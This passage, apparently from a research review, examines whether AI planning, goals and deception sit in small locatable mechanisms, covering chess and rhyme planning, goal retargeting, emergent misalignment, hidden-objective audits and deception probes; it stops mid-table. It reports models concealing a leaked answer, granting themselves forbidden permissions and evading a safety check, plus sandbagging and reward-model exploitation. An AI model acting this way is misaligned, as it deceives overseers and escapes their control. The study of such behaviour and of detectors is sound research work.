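Even a perfect reading of Leela's look-ahead would not be enough to predict its moves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela would make if its later layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, the right move was the top choice in a middle layer but not in the final output. Using selection criteria similar to Jenner and colleagues', they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

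The look-ahead was still working in these positions. Patching, deleting links between squares and probing gave much the same pattern as in solved puzzles, though the effects of patching and deleting links were somewhat smaller. The network's separate estimate of the chance of winning was also higher after the correct move than after the chosen one in 97.0 per cent of cases. But the correct moves were mostly sacrifices, and later layers increasingly favoured quiet moves that kept the king safe. In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first until the last MLP layer.

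When the researchers steered the network away from its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. This supports their explanation that a learned habit had overridden the look-ahead. The habit makes sense because giving away a queen is usually a mistake, but it is a serious problem for the premise that understanding the compact parts is enough. Leela's move depends on both its look-ahead and the habits that can override it, so an analyst who had studied only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions.

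### Playing well without a search program

Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a transformer on positions that the engine Stockfish had evaluated, and it played at a very high level. "Without search" means that no search program was added to the network, which could still be searching internally. Jenner and colleagues point out that it is similar to Leela in architecture and strength, so it may well have learned to look ahead too. The result therefore doesn't establish that good chess needs only pattern recognition, though people sometimes cite it as evidence for that.

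Othello-GPT is a better example of a network that relies on habits. This small transformer learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello using only lists of earlier moves. A 2024 analysis, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found that it works out the state of the board from many local rules, each covering a particular arrangement of a few squares. The game's own rules are short. A new piece captures any unbroken line of enemy pieces between itself and another piece of the same colour. Researchers had earlier been able to read the state of the board from the network's activations, which suggested that it might have learned these rules.

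Othello-GPT's task required only legal moves, not planning, so its failure to plan means little. It is more relevant to how networks represent the rules of their world. A planner has to predict the effects of its actions, and if those predictions come from hundreds of local rules, the planner can be compact even though the part that makes the predictions is not. In Sokoban, the network's architecture may have prevented it from learning so many separate rules by forcing it to use the same weights on every square.

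### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming verse is a convenient place to look for planning in language models, because the last word of a line limits what can come before it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku finished a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The second line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

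This shows that the model had chosen a word several steps ahead and that the choice shaped what it wrote. The explanation covers individual prompts, so it gives little evidence of how often models do this. Taufeeque and colleagues contrast this kind of explanation with their own, which is based on the weights and applies to every input.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tried to measure planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning if it represents a future word and that representation causes the word to appear and shapes the text leading up to it. For example, a model that is about to write "accountant" has to write "an" rather than "a" first. In models that could do this, features for "accountant" caused the choice of "an". The ability grew with model size, though the less successful 4- and 8-billion-parameter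 models already had the beginnings of the mechanism. With couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

Probe results also suggest that planning depends on model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break and at later positions. If a model prepares the rhyme before starting the line, the probe should do better at the line break than at the first word the model generates. In Gemma 3, this accuracy gap rose from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, only the largest model had a gap clearly above zero.

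*What's the plan?* (2026) credits models with planning more readily, and finds some even in the smallest models it tested, on both rhymes and question answering. Its measures include how early in the line the planned rhyme begins to affect the output and how much the rhyme shifts the output towards words that lead up to it. By these measures, planning increased with model size and with *instruction tuning*, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The studies probably disagree partly because they count different things as planning. A model can steer towards a rhyme halfway through a line without having chosen it at the line break.

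Rhyme planning supports compactness mainly by providing handles for changing what the model writes. Changing the feature for "rabbit" redirects the sentence, much as changing the destination redirects the route planner. But to write a sensible line that ends in "rabbit", the model needs long-tailed knowledge of grammar, rabbits, hunger and how words sound, and these experiments give no short description of how it uses that knowledge. They also don't show that the same mechanism is active on a large share of text. Planning for "an accountant" suggests that the ability isn't restricted to verse, but choosing one word in advance is far simpler than comparing several courses of action.

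### Training transformers to search

Researchers can train a small transformer on a task that requires search, rather than look for a planner in a finished language model. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave a model a list of links between points, a start and a goal, and trained it to find the next step on a path from the start to the goal. The model learned to do this when it was trained on the right mix of examples.

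For each point, the model keeps a set of points reachable from it, and each layer combines these sets into larger ones, much as in the doubling method for mazes. This procedure is short to describe and works on networks of links that the model has never seen. It is more general than the Sokoban planner because it accepts any start and goal, but it still needs a complete list of the links.

The task became harder to learn as the networks of links grew, and neither adding parameters nor letting the model write out its search step by step solved the problem. These were small models trained from scratch on a single artificial task, so the results don't set a limit on what large models can do after much broader training. But the results show that training may not produce a short search procedure on larger problems even when it does on smaller problems of the same kind.

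### No account yet of a frontier agent

None of these studies explains how a leading AI agent plans a task with many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. Taufeeque and colleagues, who describe the most complete planner in these studies, say it is still unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise for a goal.

The methods that worked on games would be hard to apply to software agents. In Sokoban and chess, the network represents each part of the plan in its activations for the square involved, so researchers had a good idea of where to look. They also knew what to look for, because they could watch the finished solution or look up the winning line. A software agent has no board, and it might reach the same result through thousands of sequences of actions. It can also write down part of its plan and keep the rest in its activations, so an explanation would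 have to cover both parts and how they affect each other.

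## Is a model's goal held in a small, editable place?

The Sokoban network's goal is always to put boxes on targets, and Leela's is always to win at chess. The researchers who found planning in these networks could change particular plans but did not try to change the goals behind them. For safety, overwriting a planner's goal while leaving the rest of the network alone would be much more useful than changing particular plans.

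### The proposal

John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) turned this idea into a safety plan with the slogan "Just Retarget the Search":

1. Find the AI's internal concept of whatever it ought to pursue, such as the user's intention.
2. Find its internal search process.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept.

The plan assumes that the AI's concepts resemble ours closely enough to include the right one, which Wentworth calls natural abstraction, and that the AI has a search process that can be given a new goal. Even so, he expects complications. Developers may have to build the target out of the AI's concepts rather than pick a ready-made one. They would probably also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it was only partly formed, because a misaligned AI could emerge if they waited.

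Alignment researchers often distinguish *outer alignment*, choosing a target that would be good to pursue, from *inner alignment*, getting the system to pursue the target its developers chose. Wentworth claims that retargeting would eliminate the inner problem but leave the outer one unsolved, so he would not want to rely on it for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He adds that if either assumption fails, the system may not be very dangerous anyway. This is only partly reassuring, because a system could be hard to retarget and still be very good at something harmful. Leela, for example, plays chess extremely well, even though its look-ahead depends on machinery for particular chess pieces and nobody could point it at another game.

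In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah gave two reasons for preferring more complicated safety schemes. Such schemes don't assume that the model performs a retargetable search, and he thinks the systems that matter probably won't. They can also use interpretability tools that are too poor for retargeting a search. For example, if two AIs debate in front of a human judge and the tools reveal only whether certain neurons are active, one debater could still point out that its opponent seems to be thinking about synthesising pathogens.

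Shah and Wentworth also discussed what a developer would overwrite in a planner that sets intermediate goals. Wentworth would replace only the outermost goal. Shah was unsure where such a system would store the concepts.

Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about people. Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with a full understanding of the brain and the ability to edit it. Wentworth thought it would basically work, though the result would be quite different from a normal person. He gave the example of a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Someone who can do this must have a process that accepts new goals. But the colleague presumably took on these tasks for the same underlying reasons as before. The example therefore shows that people have flexible intermediate goals, but it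 doesn't show that their final goals are easy to replace.

Chatbots are flexible in much the same way. A user who asks for a poem and then for help with a tax return changes the chatbot's task through the prompt alone, without knowing anything about its internals. This only works for goals that the model accepts from its users. If training has also given it an aim of its own, such as getting high scores from whoever grades its work, a new prompt might not change that aim.

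Another commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, which speeds up its search with heuristics that are only useful for winning. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but it would perform badly because those heuristics would no longer identify promising moves and its table of solved endgames would be useless. A third commenter replied that this would matter only if the retargeted system had to compete with others that kept their original goals.

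### Two pictures of a goal

In the simplest picture, a goal is a pointer to a concept the model already has. The largest dictionary Anthropic built for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features, so picking one takes about 25 bits. A goal that combined ten features would take about 250 bits, plus a little more to record how they fit together.

The pointer is short only for a system that already has the concept. Let g be a full specification of which outcomes count as success, and let c be a concept that the goal refers to. Then, ignoring a small correction,

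K(g) ≤ K(c) + K(g | c)

where K measures the length of the shortest description. The last term might be 25 bits while K(c) is many millions. Suppose an owner tells a builder to restore a house to how it looked in 1926. The instruction is short, and changing the year to 1886 is a tiny edit. But to carry it out, the builder has to know about wallpaper, hinges and the width of floorboards, and a neighbour who wants to know what the house will look like needs the same knowledge.

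Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, has long argued that human values are complex in this way. A future that satisfied all of them except something as minor as a dislike of boredom might consist of one pleasant experience repeated forever. If he is right, a goal like "do what people value" is short only for a system that has learned what people value. It would also be hard to check, because "what people value" and "what people approve of when asked" may be closely related concepts that lead to the same actions throughout training. An inspector would have to understand both well enough to tell which one the pointer referred to.

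*Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner set out in 2022, instead proposes a collection of context-dependent preferences, or shards, with no pointer to a goal. It proposes that these form because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, in the kinds of situation where they did so. For example, someone may want to exercise when passing the gym and want cake when passing the bakery, without consulting an overall ranking of health and pleasure. Describing what such a person will do requires listing the preferences, the situations that trigger each of them and how they compete. Retargeting the person would require changing many of the preferences or adding one strong enough to override the rest.

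Real systems could combine the two. A shard might point to a complicated concept, and a model might have one dominant goal alongside many habits left over from earlier training.

### How much a reward can specify

Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, so it is a natural suspect when a model has a goal of its own. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company, gives an argument about how much it can teach. In supervised training, a model learns something from every token of the example it is copying. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens in one attempt at a problem, called an episode, and learn only whether it passed. If the chance of passing is p, the result carries

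H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when p is one half and only 0.08 when p is 1 per cent.

A million pass-or-fail episodes therefore supply at most a million bits. At the measured rate of 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14,000 times as much. In one of the company's experiments, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, which supplied at most about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained to reason with reinforcement learning, went through 5.3 million episodes.

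If so little information arrives, a small set of new weights should be able to store it. Thinking Machines tested this with *LoRA*, or low-rank adaptation, which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

A low-rank adapter adds αBA to a weight matrix, where B is a matrix with r columns, A is a matrix with r rows, and α is a fixed scaling factor. When the rank r is 1, BA is one column multiplied by one row. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights, but its rank-1 adapter has only 8,000. Adding rank-1 adapters throughout Llama 3.1 8B takes about 3 million numbers. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, these adapters did as well as retraining all 8 billion weights. In supervised training on larger datasets, low-rank adapters fell behind full retraining at a point that depended on their size, as one would expect if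 they had run out of capacity.

In this argument, only the pass/fail results of the training run can vary. The starting weights, the problems, the program and its random numbers are all fixed. With n episodes there are at most 2ⁿ sequences of passes and fails, so training could produce at most 2ⁿ networks, and about n bits are enough to identify the one it did produce. Any goal the training instilled therefore has a description of at most about n bits, *given everything held fixed*.

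This limit still allows for a very complicated goal. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it is 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, which is roughly the text of a long novel and over a thousand times the length of the route planner's code. The limit is higher when training uses more than pass-or-fail grades. A score with 256 levels, for instance, can carry up to 8 bits per episode.

More importantly, the bound takes the starting weights as given. A single bit could in principle select between two elaborate characters the model had already learned to imitate, even though neither would have a short description by itself. The bound also doesn't show where the change is, since reinforcement learning may alter billions of weights slightly to record a small amount of information. And it doesn't cover goals a model learned from its pretraining text.

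### Thirteen numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, found that far fewer than 3 million numbers may be enough. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix like this:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the two strongest patterns in the original matrix, and the Ps are small, fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which several weight matrices can share.

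With 13 trained numbers (26 bytes), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved about 91 per cent of a set of school maths problems. It is unclear how much of this was improvement, because the paper's text puts the untrained model's score at 76 per cent, but its results table gives 88.2 per cent and lists 76.0 for a smaller model. The gains on harder tests are more convincing. Averaged over six sets of problems, the score rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent with 13 numbers and to 53.2 with 196. Retraining all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2. Supervised training with so few numbers did much worse than reinforcement learning.

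A method for solving competition problems would not fit in 26 bytes. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. Two of their other results support this. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Larger models also needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones to get within 5 per cent of their best performance. The number of trained parameters therefore probably reflects how much the model still lacked rather than how complicated the skill is, since the skill doesn't get simpler as the model grows.

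Like the fire alarm lever, the 13 numbers can be simple because they activate a large structure that already existed, in this case one built by pretraining. The same may be true whenever a tiny edit has a large effect on a model, so to find out whether a goal is simple, one has to examine what the edit activates. The 13 numbers also alter weight matrices throughout the network, not just in a small part of it. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, where the prompt supplies the goal, so their experiment shows how few numbers can bring out an ability but doesn't test how many it would take to give a model a new goal.

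### A network that looks for cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal inside a small agent, a 3.5-million-parameter network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to move a mouse through mazes. In training, the reward was cheese, always placed in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

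In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted whether it would do so with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The mouse was more drawn to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the number of steps needed to reach it. This suggests two aims whose strength depends on the situation, which is closer to shard theory than to a single pointer.

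About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of them tracked the position of the cheese. To test this, they replaced the activations in those 11 channels with activations from a different maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the point where the routes diverged in 40 per cent of mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

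They could also redirect the mouse by setting one of the 32,768 activations in that layer to a high positive value. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured success by averaging the network's probabilities for each correct step along the route to a target, then averaging over all the squares the mouse could be sent to. The score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. Redirection became less effective the further the target lay from the path to the top-right corner.

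These edits fall short of retargeting in Wentworth's sense, in which the network would still represent the cheese's location correctly but steer the mouse toward something else. The 11 channels record where the cheese is, so changing them seems to make the network misrepresent that location rather than give it a new goal. Another of the team's experiments supports this interpretation. They calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the network ran made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, and it often behaved as if the maze had none. Adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese.

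The team describes the goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". A small edit can therefore redirect the network, even though its goal is not stored in one small place.

### Borrowed weights

*Searching for Goals*, an undated blog post, describes an attempt to retarget an agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. Craftax requires more kinds of skill than finding a maze exit, because a player has to gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps. The agent's designers hoped that such a varied game would encourage long-term reasoning that they could redirect toward different goals.

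The researchers first trained probes to read the Craftax agent's current goal from its activations. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observations, because a player's surroundings and possessions often make the next task obvious. Steering the agent along the directions the probes found did not make it pursue other goals. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, the activations revealed far more about its plans than the board did. The Craftax results give no sign that the agent represents its goal, but they don't rule it out, since the probes could detect only simple linear patterns.

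Changing the weights worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one for killing cows, and penalised large changes to the weights. They then copied only the most-changed weights into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained one on the new task.

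But they found no general slot for goals. Each reward had its own set of weights, and finding each set took another round of training. *Searching for Goals* concludes that the agent has "at least partially" retargetable reflexes and no retargetable long-horizon reasoning. Training the agent to gather coal may have only strengthened its existing coal-gathering habits, much as shard theory would predict. The edits were also much longer than a pointer. Specifying which 500 weights to change takes about 7,400 bits, and their values take another 8,000 at 16 bits each, compared with 26 bits for the navigation program's destination.

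The post suggests that agents built on language models might be easier to retarget, because they may have learned goals about nearly everything from their training text. This seems plausible, but it also means their goals could draw on much more of the long tail.

### Choosing a villain

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They had discovered *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied what had changed inside the model.

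The OpenAI team first produced the effect in other ways. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance, and tested it on 44 unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, and it became misaligned in several domains. The reward carried far less information than a set of written examples, so they suggest that this kind of misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

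To look for that representation, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o. They then worked through these steps:

1. Run the original and the misaligned models on the 44 questions, and measure how much the average activation of each feature has risen.
2. Select the 1,000 features that look most interesting by this measure.
3. Add each one's direction to the original model's activations and see whether the model becomes misaligned.
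4. Keep the features with the strongest effects, and check that subtracting their directions makes the misaligned models behave better.

Ten features remained. The team called the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature because, in the pretraining text, it is most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. The rise in its activation alone separated every misaligned model in their main comparison from every well-behaved one. Its activation also began to rise when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers in their test.

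Picking out one of 2.1 million features takes 21 bits, even fewer than the navigation program's destination takes. But the feature's direction only refers to a type of character, and a full description of what that character would do has to include the Ponzi scheme, the bank robbery and whatever else the model has read about villains.

Wang and colleagues also describe work by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025), who induced misalignment with smaller changes, down to a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 14,000 columns, such an adapter has 19,000 trained numbers, compared with 70 million in the full matrix. In models with as few as 14 billion parameters, up to 40 per cent of answers were misaligned while 99 per cent remained coherent. In related work, Soligo and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations during good answers from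 its average during bad ones. Adding the resulting direction made a well-behaved model misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models improved their behaviour.

A shared direction suggests that different kinds of bad training lead to a common state, but this does not explain everything. Soligo and colleagues also found separate directions for particular kinds of misbehaviour. In OpenAI's experiments, steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering it towards a feature for sarcasm and satire did reduce its accuracy. Models trained on different bad examples misbehaved in different ways, and none of them matched the effect of steering towards any single feature.

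There are also several ways to reverse the change. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature for the model's usual helpful character, whose activation fell more than any other feature's in the misaligned models. Turning it back up brought misalignment below 1 per cent. In the earlier study, training on about 120 examples of secure code had almost the same effect, and training on good health advice worked nearly as well. If strengthening the assistant feature, weakening the villain feature and training briefly on good advice all restore the model's behaviour, then a successful edit does not show that the edited part is the one place where the goal is stored.

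It isn't clear that these models have a new goal. The test questions mostly ask for advice and opinions, and a model can answer them like a comic-book villain without trying to achieve anything. To show a change of goal, researchers would have to give the model a long task and find that it worked towards a harmful outcome, adjusting its plans when it met obstacles.

### An objective that someone hid on purpose

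Marks and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to testing for a goal in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a language model about the faults of *reward models*, the networks that developers train to predict which answers people will prefer. They then trained it to exploit some of those faults. Afterwards, it also exploited other faults that it had learned about but that training had never rewarded it for exploiting.

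One would expect this from a pointer. The model behaved as though its objective were to do whatever reward models rate highly, and it filled in the details from its knowledge. That objective is short to state, but an auditor would also need the list of faults to predict what the model would do.

Marks and colleagues then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective or how it had been trained. Three teams worked it out, using several methods including sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data. Wang and colleagues point out that this test is harder than their own, because they knew what misbehaviour to look for and could compare the model before and after a short period of training.

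The audit tested whether people could discover the model's objective, but it didn't test whether they could replace it. A feature that responds to the faults of reward models also doesn't establish what a model is pursuing, because a model that has only read about those faults, or one whose job is to correct them, might have the same feature. An auditor has to find out whether that knowledge guides what the model does, and the teams in the audit could use the model's behaviour and training data as well as its activations.

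## Is deception one thing that can be located?

A model with an aim that its developers would reject has a reason to hide it. It might lie about its aim, or behave well only when someone seems to be watching, so its behaviour would be a poor guide to what it is trying to do. Many researchers therefore want a *deception detector*, a tool for detecting from a model's activations whether it is trying to mislead someone. Such a tool would be much easier to build if deception were a single small mechanism.

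### What a deceiver needs

Suppose a man is selling a van that was once flooded. To deceive a buyer strategically, he has to know about the flood and have some idea of what the buyer believes now and will believe after talking to him. He also needs an aim that the buyer's mistake would serve, such as a higher price, and he has to choose his words because of their effect on the buyer's beliefs.

It is debatable whether language models have beliefs at all. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) treat a system as having a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps people predict what it will do.

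*Beliefs about what is true* draw on the whole long tail of knowledge, because a model can lie about anything it knows. But the network may represent its judgment of whether a statement is true in a simple form. Several studies have found that activations separate well-known true statements from false ones. If the network represents truth the same way for every subject, an analyst could read its judgment without knowing how it was reached.

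*A model of the listener* seems harder to make compact. Language models can infer a user's age, education and preferences from conversation, and recording that the buyer doesn't know about the flood takes only one bit. But to work out that the buyer won't look for silt under the seats, the seller has to know about vans, floods and buyers.

*The aim* could be as short as a pointer to a concept, and it need not be malicious. A model might mislead someone just to finish its task.

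The choice to deceive could come from a small switch that replaces a true answer with a false one. It could also come from a general planner that chooses what to say as it chooses any other action, by picking whatever best serves its goal. In that case, the network would have no separate part for deceiving.

### Lies, intentions and omissions

The seller could say that the van has never been near a flood, while believing this is false. He could instead say, truthfully, that it has never failed to start, hoping the buyer will conclude that it is in good condition. Or he could avoid the subject. All three can leave the buyer with the same false belief, but a detector would need different information to catch each.

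To detect the lie, a detector would have to compare the statement with what the seller believes. To detect the true but misleading statement, it would have to identify why he said it. The omission provides no statement to check, so the detector would have to identify what the buyer was unaware of and would have wanted to hear. A detector of false statements would miss the misleading truth and the omission. It might also flag a novelist, who writes falsehoods without misleading anyone.

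Definitions of deception differ on whether the model's intent and beliefs matter. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) counts output as deceptive if it misrepresents reality, appears strategically misleading or fails to disclose information, and makes no assumptions about what the model believes. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts so that someone believes something the model considers false. A model that carelessly leaves out a caveat could be deceptive by the first definition but not by the second.

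### Tracing a lie told on request

The simplest lie to study is one that the experimenter asks for. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told LLaMA-2-70b-chat either to be honest or to lie about whether simple statements were true. They used only statements that a smaller model had judged correctly with high confidence, so a wrong answer was unlikely to be an honest mistake. With the best prompts, the model was right more than 95 per cent of the time when told to be honest and less than 5 per cent of the time when told to lie. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so a score near zero suggests that the model worked out the correct answer and then gave the opposite.

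Two experiments pointed to the same part of the network. In the first, the team trained probes to recognise true statements in honest runs, then applied them to lying runs. Some probes from the early and middle layers were about 90 per cent accurate. After about layer 23, many were about 10 per cent accurate, meaning they usually gave the opposite of the right answer.

The second experiment used activation patching. Copying the attention activations in layers 19 to 23 from an honest run into a lying run raised the share of correct answers from 2 to 63 per cent. The team then left out one attention head at a time and found that only 46 heads in these layers, 0.9 per cent of all the heads in the model, made the patch work better. Copying those 46 alone produced 83 per cent correct answers on scientific facts and between 40 and 72 per cent on five other topics. *Representations in Motion* (2026)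 also found that the heads with the largest causal effects were concentrated in a few neighbouring layers.

Instructed lying therefore seems to depend on few parts, which offer a fairly small target for intervention. But one of the team's lying prompts told the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones. A model can do this without considering what the user believes or having any reason to mislead them. The experiment located the reversal of an answer, which is only a small part of what the van seller has to do.

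### Probes for the intention to deceive

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tried to detect the intention rather than the false statement. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world, and then supplied the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. A probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. It computes

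p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

where a is the activation vector at one token, and training sets the direction w and the number b. The output p is the estimated probability that the instruction was the deceptive one. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement, so that the probe would have to rely on the model's apparent intention rather than on whether the completed statement was true.

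They then tested the probe on more elaborate scenarios. In one, the model plays a trading bot that gets an inside tip and can trade on it, against company policy. Its boss later asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model deliberately underperforms on a safety test. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report that the probe had an AUROC above 0.96 in such tests. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive reply a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

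This is an impressive result for such simple training data, but AUROC doesn't determine how many false alarms a probe raises. A probe whose only error was to give its highest scores to 4 per cent of honest replies would have an AUROC of 0.96, but it couldn't catch any deceptive replies without wrongly flagging 40,000 of every million honest ones. A probe whose only error was to give its lowest scores to 4 per cent of deceptive replies would have the same AUROC, and it could catch the other 96 per cent with no false alarms.

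The real probe sometimes fired on honest replies. In later tests, probes of this type often flagged fiction and role-play too, so they may partly detect the difference between recalling facts and inventing things.

### Concealment inside a 2026 model

Staged scenarios don't show what happens when a model works on ordinary tasks. Anthropic studied this in Claude Mythos Preview and published the results in April 2026 in the model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks. The company chose sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and cheating. It flagged training transcripts in which one of these features was unusually active, and discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.

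Anthropic also examined two cover-ups by early versions of the model. In one, the instructions barred the model from reading certain database records because they contained the answer to the task. While working on an unrelated problem, the model ran an overly broad search and saw the answer. No worrying feature was active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. It then submitted the leaked number without saying where it came from, and widened the margin of error so that it would look "tight but not implausibly tight". As it did this, features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active. The number was correct, so the deception was mostly in omitting its source.

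In the other case, the model gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have by inserting code into a configuration file, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave a plausible technical reason for this, but a strategic manipulation feature was active during the clean-up. Anthropic did not observe such cover-ups in the final version.

The model's written reasoning would have raised suspicion in both cases. The model described its margin of error in the words quoted above and called the configuration trick "sneaky". In a third case, an automated safety check stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model then wrote a comment telling the user to add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned neither.

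However, a second tool suggested that the model considered this workaround legitimate. The tool is a version of the model that Anthropic trained to describe activations in words. Anthropic concluded that the features indicated that the model was evading a check, but not that it believed this was wrong. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that such descriptions also showed Mythos Preview considering how to avoid detection when it cheated on a training task. The system card warns that these descriptions can contain invented details.

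Turning a feature up can also suppress the same behavior as turning it down. In one session, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials. When Anthropic turned down a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model worked on the task by ordinary means instead. When Anthropic turned the feature up, the model tended to stop searching as well, but because it judged the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic suspects that the feature represents both the idea of a risky action and disapproval of it. The effects of individual features also often changed during training, so a feature that influences a behavior in one way at one stage may work differently at another.

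These cases are good evidence that a model's activations can contain information about concealment in realistic work. They don't suggest that there is a single deception feature, since several were active. They also can't show how much concealment the monitoring missed.

### One detector or many?

If deception were one mechanism, a probe trained to detect one kind should also detect the others. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on the model Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the statements, the layer and the tokens used. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in the probes' performance.

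On ten test sets covering different kinds of deception, the instructions from Goldowsky-Dill's study gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe scored 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each test set, from those aimed at particular kinds of deception, gave 0.797, but this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. On a set in which prompts put the model under pressure to lie, the original instructions scored 0.374, worse than guessing, and the best alternative scored 0.697.

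By contrast, a probe trained on part of a test set and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the activations usually contained enough information to separate deceptive from honest replies within a set. These probes may have relied on peculiarities of each set, but the results give little support to the idea of a single direction for deception.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what earlier probes were really detecting. They had three models answer factual questions, first as a helpful assistant and then as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most probes told the true answers from the false ones fairly well, but the character description alone gave the difference away. In a harder test, the researchers placed both answers after the same description.

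They also tested whether the probes could distinguish truth from obedience. For example, they asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared the correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data for the probe | Different descriptions | Same description | Obedience test |
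|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
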